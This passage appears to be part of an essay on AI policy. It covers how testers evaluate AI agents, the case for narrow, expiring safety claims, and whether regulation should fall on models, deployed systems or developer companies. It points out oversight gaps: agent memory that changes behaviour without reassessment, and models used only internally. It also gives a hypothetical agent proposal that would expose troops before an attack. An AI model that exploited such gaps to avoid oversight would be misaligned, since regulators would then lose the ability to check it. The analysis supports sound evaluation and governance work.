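Testers also save work by grouping similar cases and trying one from each group. Suppose an agent proposes moving a military maintenance team to another base and, separately, moving a unit that protects the main force, which would leave that force exposed an hour before an attack. If testers group both proposals as "unit reassignments" and check only the first, they miss the dangerous one. Hamlet's input classes have the same weakness when they are too broad.

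Richard and colleagues say the problem lies in the argument that connects test evidence to a claim about the system in use. Even if the tests are sound and the paperwork is complete, the tested system may no longer match the one in service closely enough. They recommend narrower claims, each with an expiry condition and a named owner. For the refund assistant, "the assistant is safe" could become "the assistant is safe for refunds of up to $100 under the current policy and with the current tools." That claim would lapse after three months, or sooner if any of these conditions changed.

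The study inferred the gaps by comparing documents with the known properties of agents, without testing any agents. The armed forces may also have better methods that are classified or undocumented. The examples are still persuasive because each depends only on an ordinary feature of agents, such as memory.

Medical device regulators no longer rely only on one-off approval. Mirto and colleagues point to binding EU rules on monitoring devices after sale, and to final US guidance on change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes the provider planned for in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider might therefore describe an agent's memory once and never face a second assessment,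 however much the stored records alter the agent's behaviour, though it would still have to monitor the system in use.

### Who should carry the duty?

One argument for regulating models is cost. If a proper test for help with biological weapons cost $200,000, testing one model would cost that much once, while testing 1,000 applications built on it would cost $200 million. Few of the firms building those applications would employ a biologist. Model developers also control the training, which nobody else can inspect or change. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without the original safeguards, so a test after release may come too late.

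Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a model property, mainly because a regulator who looks only at the model can't see what people will do with it. Training compute is also a crude way to decide which models need the strictest tests. A model below the compute threshold may do more in a good harness than a larger model in a poor one, and harnesses keep improving after a model's release.

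Regulating systems puts the duty closer to the harm. A system for ranking job applicants has a definite purpose, so a tester can say what counts as a failure and whom it would harm. Its builder also controls the limits around the model, such as the $100 rule. But the builder may be a small firm that has never seen the model's training data and gets no warning when the provider updates the model. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose to test against. Approving products for sale also does little about a model that its developer uses only internally. For models, the AI Act's scope clause mentions only placing them on the market.

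That last gap is the best reason to regulate companies as well. An assessor inside a developer can examine a model before it goes on sale and check whether the monitoring covers every internal use, but this access now depends largely on the companies' goodwill. When METR assessed four companies, it let any of them withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, but legislators would have to decide who appoints the assessors, who pays them and which secrets a company may keep.
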